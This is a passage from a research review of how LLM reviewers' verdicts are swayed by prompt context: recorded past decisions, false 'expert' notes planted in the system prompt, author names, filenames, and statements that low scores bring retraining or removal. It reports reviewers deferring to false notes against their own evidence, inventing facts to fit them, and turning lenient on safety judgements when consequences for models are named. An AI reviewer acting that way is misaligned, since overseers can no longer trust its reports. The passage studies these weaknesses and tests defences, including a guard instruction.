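Averaging over batches does not fully solve the problem, because batching also shifts verdicts systematically. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Criteria can also interfere with each other when a reviewer judges one piece of work on several at once. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that this lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, though by less for a stronger reviewer.

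### Past cases from a database

Developers retrieve past cases so that the reviewer will treat similar cases alike. Each past case includes facts and a recorded decision, which Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The models decided refund requests and similar claims under written policies, a form of pass/fail review.

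In one example, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received the request with three similar past cases. It approved the request in none of six attempts when all three cases were marked "deny", but every time when the same cases were marked "approve", and it then cited them in its reason.

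The main experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies. Each was a close call that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request, a researcher wrote three past cases that deserved approval under the policy and three that deserved denial. All six were copies of the request with a few details changed. The table shows how often the model approved the request. Without past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

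| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts deserve approval | Facts deserve denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 points. The facts of the other cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, the model approved the request 26 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial. Three hours of play may look excessive when three other customers played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 points for the decisions and 21 for the facts. Changing the decisions raised Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 31 points, but that model decided requests only under fictional policies and was not part of the test of facts.

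The two effects partly cancelled when the records were correct. The approval rate was 44.1% next to correctly approved cases and 28.7% next to correctly denied ones, a difference of 15 points. When the records were wrong, the effects added up, and the rates were 73.6% and 5.6%, a difference of 68 points. A database full of mistakes would therefore influence the reviewer more than four times as much as an accurate one. Even accurate past cases made the model stricter, since both approval rates with correct records were below the 55.1% without any past cases.

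The stricter verdicts might have been justified if the approved cases had exposed a real weakness in the request. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the policy. The facts effect lowered approval by about 25 points on requests they would have approved and 23 points on those they would have denied, though the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 25 points in either direction. Since the effect also lowered approval of requests that deserved it, the stricter verdicts were not merely corrections.

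Recorded decisions had much more influence when the past cases closely resembled the request under review. Yao and colleagues found that changing those decisions moved approval by 43 points when the cases were close matches, but by only 9 points when they were modelled on a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell only from 29 to 22 points, which could be due to chance. Retrieval systems select the closest matches, so they tend to supply the cases whose recorded decisions have the most influence, whether or not those decisions were right.

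Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each past case again before the reviewer saw it. With a quarter of the records wrong, the errors moved decisions by 18 points if they were random and by 40 if they affected the cases most likely to be retrieved. Rechecking reduced both figures to 10 points or less, but it did not meet the study's planned goal of a 70% reduction on a measure that also counted the checking model's own mistakes. Leaving out the recorded decisions worked about as well as rechecking when the errors were random (3 points) but worse when they were targeted (17 points).

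Clear-cut cases the model had already decided in the same conversation had a weaker effect, if any. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved borderline requests 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −27 to +5. The direction again matches threshold priming.

### Scored examples as calibration

Developers sometimes include a scored example on purpose, because a model may not know how a 6 is supposed to differ from an 8. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the benefit on 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each question has four responses, and a reviewer is correct only if it scores the best one above the other three. The example was a response to another question, with a score the reviewer model had given it.

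| What GPT-5.4 received besides the standard prompt | Accuracy, one call per response | Accuracy, average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A poor response with its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| A sentence on what matters for this type of question | 74.7% | 83.6% |

With a single call, the example of a poor response raised accuracy by about two points, close to the margin of error. An example of a good response raised it by less than one point, whether it came from the same category of question or a different one. The gain disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight calls per response. One extra sentence of criteria helped more and still added two points to the eight-call average. Combining the example with the criteria gave 82.6% accuracy, no better than the criteria alone.

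This test could not measure whether an example corrects a reviewer that is too strict or too lenient overall, which is the main purpose of calibration. The reviewer saw the same example with all four responses to a question, so if the example made it stricter with all of them, their ranking would stay the same. That shift would still matter to a company with a pass mark. The results also cannot rule out that an excellent example makes ordinary work look worse and pushes it below the mark. Testing for either effect would require comparing the reviewer's scores with human scores, with and without the example.

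The examples also had scores from the model itself, each from a single call. Such a score can make a reviewer more consistent with its usual scoring, but it cannot correct a bias in that scoring, because a model that scores too high will also score the example too high.

### When an anchor is legitimate

An example can legitimately change a verdict if it helps define the standard. Suppose a publisher decides that a summary with one minor omission deserves a 4, and shows every reviewer such a summary with that score. The example is then part of the rubric because it shows what a 4 means, and a reviewer that becomes stricter after reading it may be applying the publisher's standard more accurately. A 3.2 that another reviewer already gave the summary under review is an opinion of the work, not part of the standard. If that score changes the new one, the second review is no longer independent.

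Someone with authority over the standard should have confirmed the score of any example used for calibration, and the reviewer should see the same example with every piece of work. If the example makes the reviewer too strict by a fixed amount, the publisher can detect this and lower the pass mark. The publisher cannot correct the bias this way if the reviewer sees each piece of work alongside different submissions or a different earlier score, because the shift then varies between authors. Two equally good summaries could get different verdicts because one followed a run of excellent work.

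A reviewer should follow past decisions if the organisation has made them binding, as courts often do, because they are then part of the standard. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the instructions told the model to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request, so past decisions had no authority of their own. Many companies have never decided whether past decisions are binding. If they retrieve past cases anyway, an employee's old mistake can become the rule for every similar request.

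## Colleagues' notes, author labels and stated consequences

Besides scores and past decisions, a reviewer's prompt may contain a colleague's remark, a filename with the author's name in it, or a developer's explanation of what will happen if the work fails. Of these three, only the remark is likely to point to something the reviewer can check in the work.

### One false note from an expert

One might expect a colleague's opinion to matter little when the reviewer can check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with reviewers that had the full record of a software agent's run and tools for investigating it. The reviewers could run code, query a database, open files or search the web to find out whether the agent had completed its task. The roughly 980 runs came from five datasets covering database changes, file organisation, web research,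 command-line work and fixes to real software. Checks supplied with each dataset determined which runs had succeeded. The experiment went as follows:

1. The reviewer judged each run three times without a note, and the majority verdict counted.
2. The researchers added a sentence to the system prompt. It stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and determined with confidence that the agent had left some requirements unmet. If the reviewer's own verdict had been "fail", the sentence stated that the agent had met them all.
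3. The reviewer judged the run three more times, again by majority.

The note therefore always contradicted the reviewer's first verdict, so it was true exactly when that verdict was wrong. It gave no reasons.

| Reviewer | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% (287 of 747) | 65% (150 of 232) |
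| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% (196 of 691) | 42% (120 of 289) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% (169 of 707) | 46% (126 of 273) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% (78 of 731) | 33% (81 of 247) |

The third column is the harmful flip rate. The paper's summary gives it as up to 40%, but the rate for a single reviewer on a single dataset ranged from 3% to 77%. The 77% is for Qwen3-235B on database tasks and comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet's overall rate is low largely because only 10 of its 393 correct verdicts on the software fixes changed. Sonnet had produced the runs in that dataset itself, so it may have favoured them. Without that dataset, its harmful flip rate is 20%.

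Opus was the most accurate of the four without a note and the least accurate with a false one. If the researchers had shown notes only where they were false, Opus's accuracy would have fallen from 76.3% to 47.0%, while Sonnet's would have fallen only to 66.8%. Anyone who chose a reviewer by its accuracy without notes would therefore have picked the one that false notes harmed most.

False notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. On the web research tasks, false claims of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, and false claims of success overturned 14%. The exception was the software fixes, where the figures were 21% for failure and 36% for success. Brown and colleagues suggest that the record of those runs often included passing tests, which a reviewer can easily cite when it approves the work.

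Even a casual remark had some effect. In a weaker version of the note, the writer claimed no expertise, admitted to only skimming the run, and suggested that the agent might not have finished the task (or, in the opposite case, that it might have). This note made 8% of correct verdicts wrong, compared with about 26% for the expert's note. Some of the 8% may be due to chance, because each verdict is the majority of three runs, and on a close call that majority can change from one set of runs to the next. A third set of runs, without any note, would have shown how much was due to chance.

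### Reaching the right conclusion, then deferring

A false note could mislead a reviewer in several ways, each of which would need a different remedy. Brown and colleagues therefore took a sample of the harmful flips and had three language models compare the reviewer's work with and without the note, then assign each flip to one of three types.

In over-trust, the reviewer finds the same evidence as before, reaches the right conclusion, and then changes its verdict to match the note. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The reviewer with the note confirmed that all 200 were there and that the required fields were correct. It then marked the run as failed, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

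Over-trust can also be less obvious. A web research task required links to sources, but for one source the agent's answer gave the page's name and a footnote, with no visible address. Without a note, the reviewer took the footnote to imply the link and passed the answer, but with a note that the work was incomplete, it treated the same footnote as a missing link and failed the answer. Someone reading only the second review would see a plausible objection and little sign that the note had prompted it.

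In hallucination, the reviewer invents a fact or requirement that justifies the note. For example, an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, and the reviewer confirmed this. The reviewer then argued that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one, although the folder the reviewer had checked was the one under evaluation.

A reviewer under-investigates when it stops searching once it finds something that fits the note. In one task, an agent was supposed to analyse a database with about 300,000 employees, but it created its own table with 12 rows and analysed that instead. Without a note, the reviewer counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was complete, it never queried those tables and rated the work 95% complete.

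Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The two open-weight models had more under-investigation and hallucination. These shares are approximate because the three models that classified the flips often confused the types. Three people also independently labeled 97 harmful flips, and by majority vote 73% were over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% of cases and labeled nearly three times as many flips as hallucination. Over-trust was the most common type in both sets of labels.

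Most of these reviewers already had the evidence they needed, so better tools or a larger budget for checking probably would not solve the problem. The two Claude models changed correct verdicts more often in reviews that took more steps, while the open-weight models did so less often. The correlation for the Claude models does not show that checking does harm, because difficult cases take more steps, and a reviewer that has found evidence against the note may keep looking for a way to reconcile the two.

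### The effect of wording, source and position

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 records of 138 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error. The reviewer marked the types it found, first without a note and then with a note claiming that the run contained all of them. The effect is the share of initially unmarked types that the reviewer adds when given the note. If it marks two of seven types without the note and six with it, it has added four of the five unmarked types, an effect of 80%.

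| Feature of the note | Average effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Claimed source | Domain expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no source 62%, automated checker 54%, language model 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |
| Purpose | Stating that the errors are present 46% to 65%, asking the reviewer to verify them 22% to 24% |
| Position | System prompt 77%, user message after the record 66%, inserted into the record 34% to 43% |

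An expert's opinion normally deserves more weight than an earlier model's, but the reviewer could not tell whether an expert had really written the note. Anyone who can add text to the prompt can attribute it to an expert, or write "definitely" instead of "possibly". An outdated label from a cheap screening model could therefore gain influence simply because a template describes it as an expert assessment.

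Asking the reviewer to check for the errors had less than half the effect of stating that they were present. A colleague who suspects a problem would therefore bias the reviewer less by asking it to check. Some of the remaining effect may be useful, because these runs had all failed and may have contained errors that the reviewer had missed. The experiment had no answer key for the types of error, so it measured how much the notes changed the reviewer's answers but not how often they made those answers wrong. It also used only one model.

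Moving the note out of the system prompt would only partly reduce its effect. A system prompt normally contains a developer's instructions, so a model has some reason to give it more weight. But the same claim still had about half as much effect when it appeared in the record of the run, which the reviewer was supposed to assess critically.

### Notes that corrected a wrong verdict

The notes also corrected many mistakes. In one case, an agent claimed that a director's published list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The page with the list was blocked. In two of three runs without a note, the reviewer assumed the claim was right because the film was a plausible choice. With a note that the work was incomplete, it looked for an archived copy of the page, found that the film was not on the list, and failed the work in all three runs.

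The three classifying models attributed about 33% of corrections to a decisive new check like this one and 38% to the reviewer reinterpreting evidence it already had. In the other 29%, the reviewer simply adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right, so these corrections are no more reliable than the notes behind them.

Sonnet's corrections almost exactly offset its harmful flips, so its overall accuracy was 74.7% without the notes and 75.1% with them. Opus's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. But these notes were much less accurate than a real expert's would be. They always contradicted the reviewer, so they were right only when the reviewer was wrong, 24% to 30% of the time.

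The measured rates allow a rough estimate of how accurate notes would have to be to raise the reviewer's accuracy. True notes corrected 15.3% of all of Opus's verdicts, and false ones ruined 29.3%. If notes are right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, the change in accuracy is

15.3q − 29.3(1 − q)

percentage points, assuming that a note which agrees with the reviewer changes nothing. This is positive when q is above about 66%. The same calculation gives 49% for Sonnet. Notes from a competent expert would therefore probably make both reviewers more accurate on average.

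### Is it rational to defer to an expert?

These figures support a serious objection to calling the effect a bias. If an expert is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 76%, and their errors are unrelated, the expert is right in about 74% of their disagreements. If accuracy is the only goal, the reviewer should always defer, which would raise its accuracy to 90%. Doctors and judges also give weight to expert opinion, and people don't usually consider this a defect.

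A note can be evidence, but that objection is weaker when the reviewer has settled the question by direct observation. Once the reviewer has counted 200 records in a database, an expert's general accuracy is little reason to doubt the count. The note in the experiment did not name a requirement that the agent had missed, so the reviewer had only the expert's supposed authority to weigh against its count. Deferring could still make sense if the expert had seen something the reviewer could not, but the reviewer should then report that its own checks found no fault.

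More seriously, the policy that makes the reviewer most accurate can defeat the purpose of the review. Whoever asked for a second opinion already has the expert's verdict and wants to know when it is wrong. Without a note, Opus was right on 76% of runs, so it would contradict the expert in about 76 of every 100 cases where the expert was mistaken. With the note, it would do so in only 47. A reviewer that always deferred would never contradict the expert, so its agreement would add nothing to the expert's verdict, as the earlier calculation for copied verdicts showed.

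Seeing the note also has an advantage. In cases where the expert was right, Opus would have wrongly disagreed about 24% of the time without the note but only 8% of the time with it. An organisation that investigates every disagreement might value the reduction in false alarms. It can have both by asking for a verdict without the note and then showing the note to see whether the verdict changes. The first verdict is an independent opinion, and the second is an estimate that takes the expert into account. (These figures apply the measured flip rates to an imagined expert; Brown and colleagues did not test notes of that quality.)

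Brown and colleagues prefer calibration to hiding the note. A calibrated reviewer would accept a note only when its own investigation confirmed it. This would preserve the useful corrections, but none of the prompt changes they tried achieved it. Until a reviewer can do this reliably, readers of a review need to know whether the reviewer saw someone else's verdict first.

### Answers from other agents

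In systems where several agents work on the same question, the reviewer may see what the others said before one of them gave a final answer. Their statements can influence the outcome twice, because they can change the answer and also change how the reviewer judges it. If J is the score, the total change is the sum of two parts:

J(revised answer, others shown) − J(original answer) = [J(revised answer) − J(original answer)] + [J(revised answer, others shown) − J(revised answer)]

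The first bracket measures the effect on the work, and the second measures the effect on the reviewer. For example, an original answer might score 4.0. After the agent reads some false claims, its revised answer might score 3.0 from a reviewer who hasn't seen the claims and 3.4 from one who has. A team that used only the second reviewer's score for the revised answer would conclude that the claims lowered the score by 0.6 points, though the answer got worse by a full point.

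Guerra and colleagues measured both parts. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions in one to three sentences, then answered again after reading the views of six named people. In different versions, the six people all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly.

Seeing other views had a large effect on the model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a separate classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14% when the model answered again without seeing other views, 33% after it saw six wrong views and 9% after it saw six correct ones. Calling one of the six a team leader, research director or department head raised the figure for wrong views from 26% to 40%.

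The effect depended on the model. When Guerra and colleagues added the six views to the prompt but left the TruthfulQA answer unchanged, Mistral-7B tended to raise the answer's score if the views were correct and lower it if they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear tendency on TruthfulQA but behaved like Mistral on two other sets of questions.

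The findings of such a study could therefore depend on which model is the reviewer. Mistral would exaggerate the damage done by wrong views, and GPT-4o would understate it. The experiment does not show why the models differ. A reviewer might raise its score because other people agree with the answer, or lower it because their correct statements reveal something the answer left out. The analysis did not record whether each answer agreed with the views shown, so it cannot separate these explanations.

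Guerra and colleagues suggest that reviewers could score the answer before seeing the discussion and then report whether the discussion changes the score. The order is the same as for an expert's note. Reviewers can still use any fact in the discussion that they can verify.

### Author names and institutions

An author's name or employer may correlate with a paper's quality, since researchers at well-known universities may write better papers on average, but it contains no claim about the work that a reviewer could check. A reviewer that can read the paper has direct evidence of its quality, and lowering the score because of the author's employer would penalise good work from less well-known institutions.

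In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 70B, rate 252 machine-learning papers from 1 to 10. They changed only the author details, using eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and author names typical of each university's country.

Most ratings did not change. Llama 3.1 70B gave accepted papers the same rating in 97% of comparisons between a stronger and a weaker university. Gemini showed the largest effect, preferring the stronger university in 25% of comparisons, the weaker one in 7%, and neither in 67%. When ratings differed, all nine models favoured the stronger university more often. If each of Gemini's differing ratings were one point apart, its average preference would be only 0.18 points out of 10.

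For the open models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Ministral 8B chose the same final rating in 94% of comparisons, but this more sensitive average was higher for the stronger university in 69% of all comparisons and for the weaker one in 27%. The result shows a consistent direction of bias, but it does not show that the bias is large, because differences as small as 0.01 counted.

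When QwQ-32B was the reviewer in a simulated conference with a fixed acceptance threshold, naming a stronger university moved 21.4% of papers from rejection to acceptance, and naming a weaker one moved 17.5%. Most of the change therefore came from adding any author details, not from the university's prestige. Across the four models tested, the share of papers moved to acceptance was two to seven percentage points higher for stronger universities than for weaker ones.

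Other details about the author affected ratings. Every model more often gave a higher rating to an author with 100 publications at leading venues than to one with none, and most favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. The effects of gender were smaller and varied in direction. Some written reviews mentioned the university. Gemini, for instance, wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints."

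A later experiment found no such effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) showed two models 165 papers without author details, with prestigious affiliations, or with obscure ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral-Large's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi had also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, and the affiliation did not significantly change how many the models found.

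The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found that stronger affiliations led to slightly higher scores, though the difference in Alharbi's experiment could have been due to chance. Alharbi also invented the obscure institutions, so the models could not have learned any reputation for them, whereas Macharla Vasu and colleagues used real universities.

The null result is also weak evidence about good reviewers, because these two models hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. With text alone, both models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2, which left little room to favour anyone. With an ordinary prompt, they found only 12% of the inserted errors.

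### Model names and filenames

A reviewer may also see which language model produced the work, for instance in a log or a filename. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven models score answers to 58 questions with and without the name of the model that wrote them. They report a negligible effect on factual questions and larger effects on political ones. For example, GLM 5.1 changed its score for the Indian model Sarvam M by seven points on questions about competition over computer chips.

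This is weak evidence. Of the 36 comparisons in the two main categories, three had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The striking results came from small subsets of questions, and their direction is unclear. The paper's formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive result should mean that the name lowered the score, but the text describes it as an increase.

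*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) provides much more precise measurements and tests recent models. Popov wrote four documents that had never been online and asked three models to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed. It included a person's name ("Sergey" or "Chen"), a model's name ("ChatGPT", "Claude" or "Gemini") or no author's name. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

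| Reviewer | A model's name, compared with "Sergey" or no name | Its own family's name, compared with a rival's | "Chen", compared with "Sergey" | Largest gap between two filenames for one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.68 |

The average effects were at most a fifth of a point, but some individual documents showed larger effects. Gemini's average scores were almost the same for "Chen" and "Sergey", yet it scored an economics answer 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude scored the economics answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude rather than a rival, but scored the book extract 0.56 points lower.

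Four documents are too few to establish how common such reversals are, so Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. This time, all three reviewers scored texts labeled with a model's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts labeled with a person's name. The effect of a label still depended heavily on the text. A consistent preference for some labels accounted for only 18% of the variation the labels caused in Claude's scores, compared with about 63% for the other two reviewers.

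An organisation therefore can't remove this bias by adding a fixed correction to every score. Giving every file a neutral name is the simplest solution, but it would not hide the writing itself. Even with no author in the filename, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts by their own model family 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

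The way a reviewer receives the file also affects the scores. The service that Popov used removed the real filenames, so the prompt stated them as text. In a small follow-up with one document, a filename naming Claude raised Claude's score from 3.56 to 4.25 in the original set-up. When Popov ran the test through Claude's own software, the score went from 5.57 to 5.58 with the text in the prompt, and from 4.77 to 4.49 with uploaded files. These changes in set-up moved the scores more than most labels did, so a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

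### What a low score would cause

Developers sometimes tell a reviewer why its verdict matters, perhaps hoping that it will take more care. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the verdict. Three models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. The responses ranged from safe answers and refusals to openly harmful text, and included borderline answers that left out important warnings.

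The ordinary system prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other versions added that the evaluation was part of a safety programme, audit or deployment decision, followed by one sentence about its consequences. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently removed from use; and in the last, models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people. The table shows the share of borderline responses that each reviewer classified as unsafe on two safety benchmarks.

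| Reviewer and benchmark | No consequence | Retraining | Removal | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 39% | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33% | 26% | 31% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 39% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41% | 41% | 43% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 35% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43% | 41% | 40% | 39% |

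On HarmBench, every stated consequence made every reviewer more lenient with borderline responses. The largest shift was 9.8 percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-32B when the stated consequence was wider deployment. Wider deployment ought to make a careful reviewer stricter, since a mistake would reach more people. On WildGuard, the shifts were smaller and several were toward strictness.

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of the 72 comparisons on these two benchmarks showed leniency, but that figure includes comparisons with no change. Their full tables show 46 shifts toward leniency, 16 toward strictness and 10 with no change. This is still a clear tendency, though the comparisons are not independent because they share the same responses and baselines. The tables imply average shifts toward leniency of 0.3 to 2.6 points across all types of response, depending on the reviewer and consequence.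 The paper's summary gives a higher range of 2.2 to 3.5 points.

Leniency sometimes reduced errors. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of the clearly safe answers unsafe, and stating any of the three consequences reduced this to 7%. But the threat of removal also reduced the share of openly dangerous responses the model caught, from 96% to 92%.

The consequences also may not have caused the shift. All three versions added text about an important evaluation, and none added a similar amount of text without a consequence. Mentioning an evaluation, or just making the prompt longer, might have had the same effect. This would help explain why good and bad consequences moved the verdicts in the same direction. A control that described the evaluation but omitted its consequences would separate these possibilities.

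DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched this text for signs that the reviewer was considering the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgements and conclude that reading the reasoning would not reveal the bias. That may be true, but a count of exactly zero is surprising because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which could easily appear in a discussion of harmful requests. The search may have failed, and the paper does not describe testing it on reasoning known to contain the terms.

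How strict a review should be can depend on the stakes. A company may want to reject doubtful answers from a system that serves millions of people but tolerate them in an internal prototype. If so, it should state the stricter standard in the rubric, for example by telling the reviewer to fail any answer that omits a safety warning. A reviewer told only the stakes has to infer how strict to be, and the models in this experiment often became more lenient when they should have become stricter.

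## Whether telling the reviewer to ignore material works

The easiest remedy for contamination is to leave the material in the prompt and tell the reviewer to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two added instructions with GPT-4.1. The first was to judge only by the rubric and disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers or revision metadata. The second was to reason step by step, assessing each criterion separately with evidence from the text before choosing a score. The second instruction did not mention the metadata, so it could help only if more careful assessment reduced the metadata's influence.

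### A flat response can hide the same shift

The numerical test used one summary. GPT-4.1 scored it 100 times without metadata under each instruction, and 100 times with each of four earlier scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

| Added instruction | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with metadata | Total shift | Change in new score per extra point in the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
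| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

Neither instruction reduced the total shift, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by almost half. Step-by-step reasoning also used 18% more tokens per call, compared with 6% for the warning.

The warning did not change the gap between the mean scores with and without metadata, because it raised both by about the same amount. The score with metadata rose from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark of 4, so the warning could easily look like a success to someone who saw only that score.

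The last column is also misleading. With the warning, the new score was about 4.04 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This would happen if the reviewer ignored the earlier score, but also if it deducted half a point whenever it saw one. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the published figures imply that the warning reduced the shift after an earlier score of 1.0 from about −0.82 to −0.45, but increased the shift after a 3.9 from about −0.05 to −0.47. The penalty became more even but no smaller on average. A team that only compares high earlier scores with low ones would miss this penalty, because detecting it requires a comparison with reviews done without an earlier score.

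### The same warning on compliance labels

The warning worked better on the messaging campaigns, where the metadata included a wrong label instead of a low score. In the table, the first three result columns cover the 219 samples the old classifier had labeled correctly, and the last two cover the 222 it had mislabeled.

| Added instruction | Accuracy without label | Accuracy with wrong label | Harmful flip rate | Classifier's mistakes corrected, without label | Classifier's mistakes corrected, with label |
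|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 10.2% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 13.4% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 4.3% | 29.7% | 22.5% |

On the first group, the warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy from 7.76 points to zero, though the 95% confidence interval still includes a loss of five points. Some verdicts still followed the label. Seven of the 163 that had been correct switched to the wrong label, and at least seven others changed from wrong to right, offsetting the loss.

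On the second group, the label still lowered the share of mistakes corrected by about seven points despite the warning. Over all 441 samples, the published rates imply that wrong labels reduced GPT-4.1's correct verdicts by 40 without the warning (from 215 to 175) and by 16 with it (from 229 to 213), so the warning removed more than half of the loss. The effect of step-by-step reasoning is harder to assess because, even without a label, it lowered accuracy on one group and raised it on the other.

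These results are too narrow to predict a warning's effect elsewhere. The 100 calls per condition measure the shift on that one summary precisely, but they don't show how the shift varies between texts. In the main experiment, it varied a great deal between both texts and models. With the same warning, the same model was fairly resistant to the labels but not at all to the scores. The difference could come from the type of verdict, the subject or the choice of summary. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend neither instruction for general use.

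Generic advice to be careful has done no better on simpler tasks. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate quantities after seeing an irrelevant or misleading number, and measured the share of questions on which the number clearly changed the answers. Telling the model to think carefully and cautiously raised this share from 35% to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. Having the model first set a standard for its own answer reduced the share to 25% for Llama but not for Qwen, where it was 41%.

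Training a model to reason may help more than prompting it to reason. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning mode of Qwen3-235B had the lowest shares of the eleven models tested, at 25% and 22%, though GPT-4o's was only slightly higher at 27%. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference with false reference answers.

### Four remedies for a false expert note

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using their expert's note that always contradicted the reviewer's own verdict:

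1. A guard instruction, one line in the system prompt, stated that any earlier review or stated outcome might be unreliable or adversarial, and that the reviewer should not defer to it.
2. An evidence checklist made the reviewer work out the task's requirements itself and cite something it had observed for each one.
3. A learned skill was a short set of rules, such as to verify claims instead of trusting them, drawn from the reviewer's past runs.
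4. A sufficiency gate was a second pass, without tools, that overturned any "fail" verdict that did not cite a specific observed failure.

Without a remedy, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. (These rates differ from the 11% and 33% across all Sonnet's runs, possibly because they give each dataset equal weight.) The last two columns of the table convert the changes into verdicts per 100 runs, assuming the reviewer would get 75 right without the note.

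| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Harmful flips prevented per 100 runs | Useful corrections lost per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | – | – |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The guard instruction prevented roughly two harmful flips for each useful correction it prevented. Brown and colleagues emphasise that it lowered the rate of useful corrections by more percentage points than the rate of harmful flips, but the reviewer had about three times as many correct verdicts that could flip as wrong ones that could be corrected. The evidence checklist prevented more useful corrections than harmful flips.

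The checklist may have failed because the reviewer usually gathers the right evidence and then defers to the note anyway. It can fill in every line of the checklist and still read a borderline item the way the note suggests. The gate has a similar weakness, because a reviewer that has convinced itself of an objection can cite it. The gate also cannot catch a wrong verdict of "pass".

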